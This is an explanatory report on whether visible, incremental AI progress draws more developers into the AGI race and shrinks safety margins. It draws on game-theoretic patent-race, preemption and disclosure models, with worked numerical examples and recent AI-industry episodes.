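# How visible, gradual AI progress affects who joins the race and how hard they race

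## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They compete for customers, money and researchers, and they watch each other closely. Much of their work is public because they release products, publish papers and announce test scores, and some of the rest spreads through rumours. *Visibility* is how much of a developer's progress others can see, and how soon.

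AI has grown more capable largely through *incremental progress*, meaning many small steps rather than one sudden jump, and the public has seen many of those steps. A competitor that sees such a step may work faster, and an organisation that had stayed out of the race may decide that the goal is within reach and join. Either response could shrink the *safety margin*, which is the testing, precautions and delay that a developer accepts instead of moving as fast as it can. The question is whether visible, gradual progress draws in more competitors and leaves a smaller safety margin than a sudden surprise would.

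### Why the answer is not obvious

The best-known case for gradual, visible progress comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds a technical reason. If AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching how people use the current one. If AGI instead arrives at a single moment, developers can only practice for it, and they should treat today's weaker systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. According to OpenAI, the release of ChatGPT divided the field in this way, with some observers seeing a setback for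 safety and others a chance to learn.

Competitors hardly figure in that argument. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post that tried to state OpenAI's case as strongly as possible, conceded that slow progress probably means more actors and a wider spread of powerful models than if one laboratory jumped far ahead. Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, had already explained why having many developers near the front is dangerous. Suppose the controls for an AI system take six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can take that time and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are weeks behind may lose the lead to somebody less careful. A larger group near the front is also more likely to include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

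But secrecy also has drawbacks. Nobody outside can check whether a hidden leader is using its lead for safety work, and a developer that cannot see its rivals may overestimate how close they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a formal model of states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically in order to win. On balance, open information is less risky than secret information in the model, except where a small advantage in performance strongly affects who wins.

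### Gradual or sudden, visible or hidden

Visible, gradual progress differs from a sudden surprise in both the size of the steps and whether others see them. The two can vary separately, and recent AI development has examples of large and small steps, both visible and hidden.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes estimates of how long a task leading models can complete, measured by the time it would take a human. It earlier estimated that this length was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes an update that raised the estimate to about tenfold a year. Anyone can follow these published estimates, but the progress companies make internally between releases is harder for outsiders to see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta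 and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about the pace of progress.

Sudden gains can also stay hidden, at least for a while. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a model in training since 28 August 2026 showed a "step change in performance". The company disclosed this on 8 September, when it published the model's solution to a famous open problem in mathematics.

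| | Visible to others | Hidden from others |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | METR's public estimates of the length of task that AI can complete, which have risen steadily | Improvements to companies' internal models between releases |
| Sudden | OpenAI's publication of its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026 | The leap in ability of the model behind that proof, in the days before the company announced it |

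One model moved between two cells of the table in less than two weeks, so an advance's place in the table depends on when one assesses it. Slow progress made in secret also looks like a jump to outsiders on the day of release. Isolating the effect of visibility requires comparing cases along a row, and isolating the effect of step size requires comparing them down a column. Developers have more control over visibility than over step size. A reader commenting on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected that nobody can simply choose slow progress, because the technology mostly sets the pace. Companies can, however, largely decide what to publish.

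### What an onlooker can learn

Onlookers can learn from a visible advance that a goal is achievable, who is ahead, and how the leader did it. News that the goal is achievable is a *feasibility signal*, which encourages competitors. News that someone is ahead is a *lead signal*, which discourages competitors far behind and spurs those close behind. Knowledge of the leader's method reduces the work for those who follow.

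The Navier–Stokes episode shows how hard these are to separate in practice. The equations describe how fluids move. For some 90 years mathematicians had been unable to settle whether their solutions can break down, with speeds growing without limit, and this question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On 1 September 2026, researchers at OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven. OpenAI says the rumours and the improvement in its own model together inspired it to try the model on all the open problems on the list. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of some 10,000 of them had a proof for Navier–Stokes.

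The rumours about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were partly wrong. The pair had solved a problem about the simpler Euler equations, but OpenAI believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes and learned otherwise only after finishing its own proof. A feasibility signal can evidently accompany a very large effort even when the signal is exaggerated. It is unclear how much the rumours mattered, since a company with a much stronger model might have tried the problem anyway.

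Whether OpenAI heard only of the supposed success or also learned part of the method is in dispute. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says he heard on 3 September that OpenAI had adopted the pair's unusual approach, which applies a smooth outside force to the fluid. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before the pair released it, and says the proofs differ significantly. Live Science also quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who worried that if a mere rumour can set off so much effort, researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising directions. Visible progress can therefore affect how hard people race, and racing can in turn make progress less visible.

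The effect of lead signals on rivals is less predictable than that of feasibility signals. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory whose safety warnings also hint at how advanced it is. A rival that learns the laboratory is advanced has more to gain from hurrying if it can still catch up, but is discouraged if the lead is beyond reach. Similarly, in older economic models, as summarized in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms are most willing to raise their research effort when they are close to each other in the race.

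Openness about methods has a more uniform effect than openness about capabilities. Bostrom argued that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the front. He judged that openness about capabilities alone has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but in some models risks making the race worse.

### Who is watching

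On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The software's maintainers learned from the announcement that they had flaws to fix, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model able to find them. Ding starts his analysis from these two audiences, but the announcement had others too.

Rivals already racing have staff and computers in place, so they can respond within days by bringing forward a training run or moving engineers and computing power to a new project. A possible entrant first has to raise money, hire people and secure computing power. It may decide the expense is worthwhile if it learns that the goal is reachable, or decide it has missed its chance if it learns of a strong leader. Published methods probably matter more to entrants than to established rivals, who already have much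 of the know-how.

Investors help decide who can build AI. An impressive result may lead them to fund newcomers, or to doubt the companies they already own. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025, shares in American technology companies fell sharply amid talk of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that later analysts thought existing trends had made the model's performance predictable, so investors had reacted to surprise as much as to progress.

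Governments have options that companies lack. After DeepSeek's release, several analysts urged Washington to slow China down by tightening export controls, rather than to speed up American development. A government may also take over a project. Bostrom expected visible capabilities to make this more likely, because officials could see when and where to step in. Openly shared code would make a takeover harder by spreading development across many organisations and countries. Officials can also misjudge the progress they see. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recounts that several scientists on the American atomic bomb project later blamed its lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress.

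### Entry, racing intensity and safety margin

"More racing" can mean several things, and researchers measure them differently. *Entry* is when a new organisation starts a serious attempt at the same goal, and it can be counted. *Racing intensity* is how much effort and haste existing competitors put in, and its usual signs are spending, working hours and release dates. The safety margin is the hardest to measure because outsiders seldom know how long a developer would have tested a system without rivals.

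These need not increase or decrease together. When many developers compete, each may have so little chance of winning that it spends less. Sharply rising costs can make existing competitors race harder while keeping newcomers out. A richer developer may spend more on both speed and precautions. In the formal model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the market passes a critical size.

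The danger to the world depends on what people outside the race do, as well as on how hard developers race. In a numerical illustration by Ding, a rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of public safety warnings, but the probability of an accident falls by 0.024 percentage points because defenders act on the warnings. If outsiders reward warnings more generously, the rival speeds up every time and the probability rises by 0.077 percentage points. These results come from a model with invented inputs, so their size means little, but they show that evidence of faster racing is not enough to establish greater danger.

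### Some terms from game theory

Economists treat a race as a game, a situation in which each competitor's best choice depends on what the others choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no competitor gains by changing only its own. Two developers can be stuck in a racing equilibrium even if both would do better by slowing down together. In an example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a leader whose rival never slows earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows for a time, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. A game may also have several equilibria, and at intermediate levels of risk in that model, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria.

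The *hazard rate* of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, the probability of getting through ten years without a disaster is e^(−0.02 × 10), or about 82 per cent. If the rate changes over time, its total over the period (the integral of the rate) replaces 0.02 × 10. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the hazard rate depend only on the most advanced firm's technology, so a second firm close behind adds danger only by pushing the leader to advance further. Someone who thinks every additional laboratory is another place where an accident could happen would need a different model, and would find entry more worrying.

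*Preemption* means acting earlier than one would like so that a rival does not act first. A company preempts if it wants three more months of testing but releases next week because it expects a competitor to release in six weeks.

Information is *private* when only some of the competitors have it, and *public* when all of them have it and know that the others do. The strength of OpenAI's new model was private in the first days of September 2026 and public after the 8th. Competitors may also want to see whether a rival has stopped, as well as how far it has got. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that immediately see each other stop can stop together, but if the news travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops.

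### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, and often which assumption it depends on, but not whether real developers fit those assumptions or how large an effect is. Experiments with people give more direct evidence about behaviour. An experimenter can show one group its rivals' progress, hide it from another, and attribute any difference in their choices to what they could see. But participants usually play for small sums over an hour or so, with no company or country at stake.

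Studies of patents, prediction contests and scientific research observe people competing for real rewards, sometimes under rules that change what competitors can see. These studies can measure entry and effort well, but they reveal little about the safety margin because most of the settings have no catastrophe to avoid. Past races over weapons and rockets did carry a risk of catastrophe, and archives now show what each side knew and believed. There were only a handful of these races, though, and in each one war, politics and technology changed at the same time as visibility.

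Evidence from AI companies comes from the industry in question, but it is also the easiest to over-interpret. A week after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, OpenAI expanded a programme giving selected users access to its cybersecurity tools. The programme had been running since February, so the expansion may not have been a response to Anthropic. Ding concludes that we cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Settling such a case would require knowing what the company had planned before its rival's news, and companies rarely publish such plans.

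## Patent-race models: how effort changes when rivals can see each other

Since the 1970s, economists have modelled competition to be first with an invention as a *patent race*, in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize. In a model, researchers can change what competitors see of each other while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do in a real industry. The earliest models have no intermediate progress for rivals to see. Later models divide the research into steps. In most of these, a firm works hardest when it is level with its rival, and eases off or gives up when it sees that it has fallen behind.

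### Races with a single step

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined several identical firms pursuing one invention. Each pays once, at the start, for a research programme, and a more expensive programme gives a higher hazard rate of discovery. Let x be one firm's hazard rate, c(x) the cost of its programme, X the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, V the value of the prize when somebody wins it, and r the rate at which firms discount future income. In the notation of Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, the firm's expected payoff is

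xV / (r + X) − c(x).

If r is zero, the first term is the firm's chance of winning, x/X, multiplied by the prize. A positive r makes the term smaller because a discovery takes time, 1/X on average.

Each additional rival increases X and so reduces everybody else's chance of winning. Loury found that each firm responds by buying a smaller programme, but that total effort still rises and the invention comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the way firms pay. In their version a firm pays a fixed sum f to enter and then c(x) per unit of time until somebody wins, which makes its expected payoff

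(xV − c(x)) / (r + X) − f.

Here an additional rival makes every firm work faster, which appears to be the opposite of Loury's result. But faster work also ends the race sooner, so each firm may still spend less in total. The figures below are calculated from Lee and Wilde's formula, with a prize of 9, a running cost of x²/2 and no discounting.

| Number of firms | Effort of each firm | Each firm's expected spending over the race | Each firm's expected payoff before the entry cost |
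|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

With free entry, firms keep joining until the next one would expect to lose money. If entry costs 1, five firms join and break even on average, and a sixth stays out because it would pay 1 for a chance worth 0.82. If the prize were 18, nine would join. News that makes the prize look bigger or entry look cheaper therefore brings in more firms, and all of them work faster. This can be wasteful for society, because in Loury's model too many firms enter and duplicate each other's work.

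These models explain entry well enough, but a firm in them could learn nothing by watching a rival's research. They assume that the chance of still having failed after gathering z units of knowledge is e^(−z). If a firm has already gathered u units without success, its chance of failing with z more is e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u), which is again e^(−z). Vickers calls them "not really models of races at all" because neither firm can be ahead, since a laboratory that has worked for ten years without success is no closer to the answer than one that has just opened.

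### Races with several steps

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which a firm's chance of success depends on its experience. In the first model, two firms have hazard rates that rise the longer they work, and the prize would cover the research costs of one firm but not both. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

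To see why, suppose both firms kept going. The firm that started earlier would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival. From then on it would never quit, and the later firm, still expecting a loss, would have to drop out. The later firm can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to start, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's.

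Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar for two firms that take turns to move towards a finishing line. In their model, being ahead depends on each firm's distance from the line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it works. Once one firm is far enough ahead in this sense, the other stops trying and the leader continues at the pace it would choose if it were alone. If neither has such a lead at the start, the firm that moves first immediately puts in a burst of effort to gain one.

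If AI developers behaved this way, a clear and visible lead would end the race and leave the leader free to take its time. But this result depends on the laggard being unable to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues also showed two ways that overtaking, or *leapfrogging*, can restore competition.

One is luck. In their second model, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the final one. The timing of that first invention is random, so the less experienced firm may get there first and even force its rival out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the less experienced firm may quit at the outset, try for a limited time, or continue unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early enough.

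The other is a delay in seeing what a rival is doing. In each period of their third model, a firm can stand still, take one step or take two, and neither firm sees the other's choice until the period ends. Taking two steps costs more than twice as much as taking one. If both firms reach the finish line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance of winning.

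A firm two or more steps behind gives up. A firm one step behind may sprint, taking two steps at once, in the hope that the leader takes only one. Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 0.5 and two steps cost 2, and the leader needs one more step while the laggard needs two. The laggard would always sprint to force a tie if the leader always took one step, but it would quit if the leader always took two, and the leader's second step would then be wasted. In equilibrium both firms therefore randomise. The leader takes two steps 60 per cent of the time, solely to guard against a sprint it cannot see. The laggard sprints 30 per cent of the time and otherwise quits.

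Shorter delays make such sprints less attractive. When Fudenberg and colleagues halved the delay, the laggard competed only if it was within half a step of the leader, and as the delay approached zero, any lead made it quit. In this model, better visibility reduces competition once one firm is ahead, but firms that start level still compete hard until then.

A laggard has no need to quit if each step takes an unpredictable time and it can cut its effort as far as it likes, because a very small effort costs almost nothing and may still succeed. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the laggard, and both increase their efforts as the gap closes. Vickers's thesis has a simple version, a tug-of-war that a firm wins by getting a certain number of steps ahead. When one firm is a single step ahead, it works as hard as it did when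 they were level, while the laggard works half as hard, so the leader has a two-thirds chance of taking the next step. At a gap of two steps, the leader's effort is half what it was when they were level and the laggard's is an eighth, which raises the leader's chance to four-fifths. A small lead therefore soon becomes hard to reverse.

### A two-step race worked through

Few real competitions are tugs-of-war, and Vickers also solved a race to complete a fixed number of steps. This report's own example puts a prize of 9 into Vickers's equations. Two firms each need two successes, and both always know how many each has. A firm with effort x has a hazard rate of x for its next success and pays x²/2 per unit of time. There is no discounting, so a firm without a rival would save money by working as slowly as possible, and all the effort in the example therefore comes from rivalry.

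Let W be what a firm's present position is worth to it, A what its position will be worth if it has the next success, and B what it will be worth if the rival does. If the rival's effort is y, then

W = (xA + yB − x²/2) / (x + y).

The firm chooses the effort x that maximizes W. The marginal benefit of effort is A − W, because more effort brings that gain sooner, and the marginal cost is x, the slope of x²/2. W is largest when the two are equal, so x = A − W. A firm's effort therefore equals what it would gain from its next success.

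The solution starts from the end of the race and works back.

**Both firms need one success.** The next success wins the race, so A is 9 and B is 0. The firms are in the same position and choose the same effort, which makes W = 4.5 − x/4. Combining this with x = 9 − W gives x = 6, and each firm's position is worth 3.

**One firm is ahead.** The leader needs one success and the laggard two. If the leader succeeds it wins 9, and if the laggard succeeds they are level, with positions worth 3 each. Let x now be the leader's effort and y the laggard's. The rule for the best effort makes the leader's position worth 9 − x and the laggard's 3 − y. Putting these into the formula for W gives two equations:

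x² = 2y(6 − x) and y² = 2x(3 − y).

Their solution is x ≈ 3.41 and y ≈ 2.26. The leader's position is worth about 5.59 and the laggard's only 0.74.

**When both firms need two successes**, A is 5.59 and B is 0.74. The same steps as in the final stage give x = ⅔ × (5.59 − 0.74), or about 3.2, and the race is worth about 2.4 to each firm at the start.

| Successes still needed | Effort of each firm | Combined effort |
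|---|---|---|
| Two each | 3.2 and 3.2 | 6.5 |
| One for the leader, two for the laggard | 3.4 and 2.3 | 5.7 |
| One each | 6 and 6 | 12 |

When one firm has the first success, the other cuts its effort by about 30 per cent, because a success of its own would only bring it level, in a final stage that takes much more effort. The leader speeds up slightly, but combined effort still falls by about an eighth. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of the next success, which would win it the prize. If the laggard succeeds instead, each firm has an even chance, so the leader wins about 80 per cent of the time overall. Combined effort more than doubles once the laggard catches up. News of a rival's success can therefore slow a race if it opens a gap, or speed it up if it closes one.

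Effort can depend more on the distance to a rival than on the distance to the finish. In Vickers's three-step race, again with a prize of 9, a leader's effort is 2.8 when it needs two more successes and its rival needs three, but only 1.5 when it needs one and its rival still needs three.

The example shows how firms respond to news of each other's progress, but it doesn't include a comparison case without that news. If the firms hid their progress, a firm with one success would not know whether its rival was behind or level, and both would have to plan around their guesses. Vickers thought that adding this kind of uncertainty to the earlier turn-by-turn model was probably infeasible.

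### Visible effort

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) directly compares visible and hidden effort in a simpler setting. Players choose their effort once, one after another, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With three players, a prize of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, each player puts in 0.22 if nobody can see the others' efforts, for a total of 0.67. If each player can see all earlier efforts, solving Hinnosaar's equations gives efforts of about 0.36, 0.26 and 0.17, for a total of 0.79.

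Visibility discourages the last player here too, but earlier players work harder because a large visible effort makes those who follow cut back. The followers cut back by less than the earlier players add, so total effort rises. Hinnosaar proved that more disclosure increases total effort in contests of this kind, except when there are only two identical players, where it makes no difference. Five players who see each other's efforts put in more altogether than 24 who do not.

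In the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues, one firm happens to start earlier, and its lead decides the race with little effort. If firms can instead gain a lead by working hard at the beginning, they have a reason to hurry, because a lead could discourage their rivals. However, Hinnosaar's result depends on each player choosing its effort only once. Real companies can ease off after rivals drop out, or speed up again when a rival gets close.

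### Preemption when firms see each other move

Sometimes being first depends mainly on timing, as when a firm can adopt a new technology now or wait until it is cheaper. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed preemption when each firm sees immediately that the other has adopted.

Suppose moving first is worth 10 in month 12 and one less for every month earlier, while moving second is always worth 4. A firm without a rival would wait until month 12. But if two firms both plan to move then, each can expect only 7, the average of 10 and 4, so either could do better by moving in month 11, which is worth 9. The other would then prefer month 10, and so on. If the firms can move at any moment, each has a reason to move before the other until they reach month 6, when moving first is worth 4, the same as moving second.

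Competition to be first then eliminates the whole advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, and found that it holds for two firms but not generally for more than two. In the example, competition also cuts six months of waiting. If a developer would have used those months for testing, its safety margin shrinks.

Seeing each other's moves can also help firms wait. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms move late, at the date that is best for them jointly. A firm that moved earlier would not stay ahead for long, because its rival would see the move and could follow. They contrast this with Reinganum's model in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), where firms fix their dates in advance, cannot respond to each other, and never adopt at the same time. Visible moves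 can thus lead firms either to rush or to wait together, depending partly on how much a firm gains by moving first.

### Preemption when firms hide their progress

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms see each other's moves. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, asked what changes if firms can also see each other's progress before either moves. In their model, two firms work on an invention, and each firm's version improves by random amounts at random times. Research costs money as long as it continues. At any moment a firm can patent what it has, which ends the race and leaves the other worse off. Waiting may bring a better invention, but the rival may file first.

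If progress is secret, a firm knows only that its rival has not yet filed for a patent. The longer the rival goes without filing, the more likely it seems that it has an invention nearly good enough to file. Hopenhayn and Squintani found equilibria in which each firm files once its invention exceeds a standard that falls over time. A firm that would have filed only for a major advance in the first year may file for a modest one in the third.

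When progress is public, firms lower their standards for what to patent further and sooner. A firm that sees its rival holding something worth patenting becomes willing to file a weaker invention of its own. That makes the rival more anxious, so it lowers its standard too, and both firms wait less. Secrecy limits this because neither firm knows whether the other is about to file. Under some technical conditions, Hopenhayn and Squintani proved that the race lasts longer on average when progress is private. They suggest that firms will hurry to patent less important inventions when results are more likely to leak.

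Even with secrecy, firms may file too early for their own good. When each firm's payoff from filing depends only on its own invention, firms file sooner than a team sharing the proceeds would, though secrecy brings their timing closer to the team's. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) reached a compatible result for firms that do not yet know whether they have a competitor. Private information also reduced those firms' losses from rushing.

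Visibility makes the race less intense in the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues but speeds it up in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. In the first, a laggard has to complete the remaining steps before it can win anything, so it gives up when it sees a large enough gap. In the second, a firm with a weaker invention can file for a patent at any moment and spoil the leader's chances, so the leader has a reason to hurry even when it is well ahead. AI competition has elements of both, because a company can release the model it has today but cannot declare itself the winner if it is far from AGI. Visible progress may therefore shorten the wait before releases even if it also discourages distant laggards from pursuing AGI.

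### What the models leave out

The models with several steps have only two firms, and the free-entry models have no progress for rivals to see, so none of them can show how many newcomers a visible advance would attract. Most also award a single prize to one winner. Several AI companies can earn money at once, so a company that is behind has more reason to continue than a trailing firm in these models.

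Patent-race models also leave out safety. A firm that works faster pays more for research but does not take less care, because it cannot choose how careful to be. Its success harms only its rivals, who lose the prize. To apply this kind of theory to AI, Fudenberg and Koh had to add a disaster that would end every firm's income.

Finally, the firms in these models know from the start that the invention is possible and how hard it will be, so they learn from a rival's success only that they are now further behind. Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* drops that assumption. In its model, a firm that makes no progress and hears of none gradually begins to suspect that the problem has no solution.

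## What a visible milestone tells competitors and possible entrants

A visible milestone can be evidence both that the goal is feasible and that whoever reached the milestone is ahead. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a race in which rivals receive both signals.

Firms in Choi's model do not know how hard the project is. A rival's success at an intermediate stage reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it may also show that the project is easier than the firm had feared. Choi sums up the second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" How the firm responds depends on which effect is larger.

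### When a rival's success is encouraging

Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests* (2019), worked out when each effect is stronger. In their model, two teams compete for a prize R, which goes to the first to finish two stages. At first, nobody knows whether the first stage is possible. If it is, a team at full effort completes it at hazard rate λ, and then the second at rate μ. Effort costs c per unit of time.

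Suppose one team completes the first stage and the other sees it. The laggard now knows that the stage is possible. By completing it too, the laggard would draw level, a position worth (μR − c)/2μ if nobody discounts the future. It continues if

λ × (μR − c)/2μ ≥ c.

Before the news, the laggard gave the stage only a probability p of being possible, but success would have put it in the lead. It was willing to work as long as

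pλ × (value of leading) ≥ c.

A rival's visible success therefore raises p to 1, but replaces a chance to lead with a chance to draw level.

Suppose effort costs 1 a year, the first stage takes a year on average if it is possible, and the second takes two. The table uses these formulas to show a team's expected gain per year of work on the first stage. The team works only if this gain is at least 1.

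| Prize | Team's earlier belief that the stage is possible | Gain before the rival's success | Gain after it | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 0.80 | 2.00 | Starts work |
| 6 | 80% | 2.13 | 2.00 | Keeps working |
| 3.5 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.75 | Stays out |
| 3.5 | 80% | 1.20 | 0.75 | Gives up |

A visible milestone attracts a team that had doubted the goal was achievable, provided the prize is large enough to justify competing from behind. It drives out a team that already believed in the goal but could justify the expense only with a good chance of leading. An organisation considering entry faces much the same choice as a team that has not started. If AGI would be worth far more than it costs to pursue, visible milestones should therefore attract entrants, at least while potential entrants still doubt that the goal is within reach.

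Doubts about feasibility shrink as milestones accumulate. Bimpikis and colleagues expect milestones to encourage competitors more than discourage them early in a contest, when feasibility is uncertain and laggards have time to catch up. Near the end, competitors already know the goal is feasible, and each further success mainly shows laggards how far behind they are.

Who succeeds also matters. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) found that drug developers invested less in a therapeutic area after a strong rival announced an early trial there, but more after a weak rival did. One plausible explanation is that a weak rival's success is better evidence that the task is easy, and a weak rival's lead is less of a threat.

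A milestone is stronger evidence that a competitor's project is feasible when the two projects are similar. In the model in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025), a leader's announcement deters a follower whose chances of success have little to do with the leader's, but prompts a follower with a closely related project to start research. Consistent with this, American firms in the paper's data issued press releases about pending patents more often in industries where competitors' products, and so presumably their research, were less alike. But the data cover when leaders announced, not how followers reacted. Leading AI companies use similar methods, so the model would predict that one company's success encourages others.

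A rival's effort can also be a sign that the prize is valuable. *Fighting for Lemons* models competitors who each have private information about what the prize is worth. Losing an early round suggests that the rival values the prize highly, which partly offsets the discouragement of falling behind.

### When nobody succeeds

Visibility also lets competitors see each other fail. Suppose two teams in the earlier example initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the first stage is possible, and neither completes it in a year. They lower the probability to 12 per cent if each can see the other's progress, but only to 24 per cent if neither can, because the other team may have succeeded without announcing it. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, similarly found that firms become pessimistic as time passes without success, cut their investment and may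 leave the race. Visibility can therefore increase effort when a field is advancing and reduce it when the field is stuck.

Bimpikis and colleagues studied when a contest organiser who wants an innovation should reveal teams' progress. For the same expected prize money, hiding progress on the first stage made eventual success more likely, because teams took longer to give up. Revealing it immediately led to faster completion when the contest succeeded, because teams that were behind stayed in once they learned the stage was possible.

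A silent period followed by an announcement did better than immediate disclosure, and also better than complete secrecy if there was enough doubt that the first stage was possible and the second stage took very long. Late in a contest, when nobody doubts feasibility, immediate news of a leader may make the other team quit, while complete silence makes each team suspect it is behind and ease off. Regular announcements work best at that point, because hearing that nobody has advanced restores hope.

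Competitors may create their own silent periods. The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendation algorithm by 10 per cent, had a public leaderboard, but most teams posted their progress only near the deadlines for annual awards, according to Bimpikis and colleagues. The organiser in their model wants as much effort as possible, so a regulator hoping to calm a race might want to avoid the designs that work best for the organiser.

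### What firms choose to reveal

Outside organised contests, firms largely decide what others see. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, modelled a leader that can publish a half-finished result. Publishing shows that the leader intends to continue, which may make its rival quit, but it also gives the rival useful knowledge.

In Gill's model, each firm has an intermediate result with a quality between 0 and 1. A firm that continues pays a development cost and gets a product whose value is equally likely to be anything between that quality and 1. If both firms continue, competition reduces what each earns. Suppose development costs 0.4 and competition leaves each firm with 60 per cent of its product's value. A follower that expects the leader to continue then quits if its own result is below one-third, but it always continues if it expects the leader to stop.

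Now suppose publication lets a weaker follower close half the gap to the leader's result. If the leader publishes a result of 0.5, a follower below about 0.17 still quits. But if the leader publishes 0.9, even a follower starting from zero rises to 0.45 and continues. Gill found that leaders may therefore publish promising results and keep very good ones secret when development costs are moderate and competition is weak.

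Leaders have less to gain from disclosure when development is cheap, because followers will continue anyway. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, followers assume that a silent leader is still working, so the leader doesn't need to prove that it is. At high costs, there is an equilibrium in which the leader always discloses if it continues, and the follower always quits.

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, considered firms that can prove they have made a breakthrough without giving away how. Both firms know that the goal is achievable, so the announcement is purely a lead signal. It discourages a rival that has no breakthrough, but a rival that secretly has one works harder on learning that the race is close. Kocourek's numerical results depend on how hard the research is:

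- If breakthroughs take a long time, a firm reveals its own at once, because its rival probably has none and will not have one soon.
- If breakthroughs come easily, firms never reveal them.
- In between, each firm would like to reveal but prefers to wait for the other to go first. Once one has revealed, the other keeps any breakthrough of its own secret for good.

According to Ding, more recent work reaches similar conclusions. In a 2026 paper with the same title, Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In *Strategic disclosure in R&D races* (2026), Shao, Wu and Zhang assume that a milestone shows both that the technology is feasible and that the firm is ahead. They find that firms disclose when deterrence is the stronger effect.

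If these models are right, firms mostly publicise the milestones that discourage rivals, so the public sees a biased sample of what they achieve. But the leading firms in the models care only about how a rival will respond. Real AI companies also announce results to win customers, investors and staff, and may do so even when the news encourages competitors.

Timing also biases which successes rivals see. Choi assumed that firms always see each other's successes, but Song and Zhao let firms hide a first-stage success and found that a firm discloses an early one and conceals a late one. Disclosing an early success earns an immediate reward, and the rival still has enough hope that it would be unlikely to quit soon even if the firm kept quiet. Later the rival is close to giving up, so the firm conceals its success and waits for the rival to leave, which means that a long silence does not show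 that nobody has succeeded. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) had reached a similar result.

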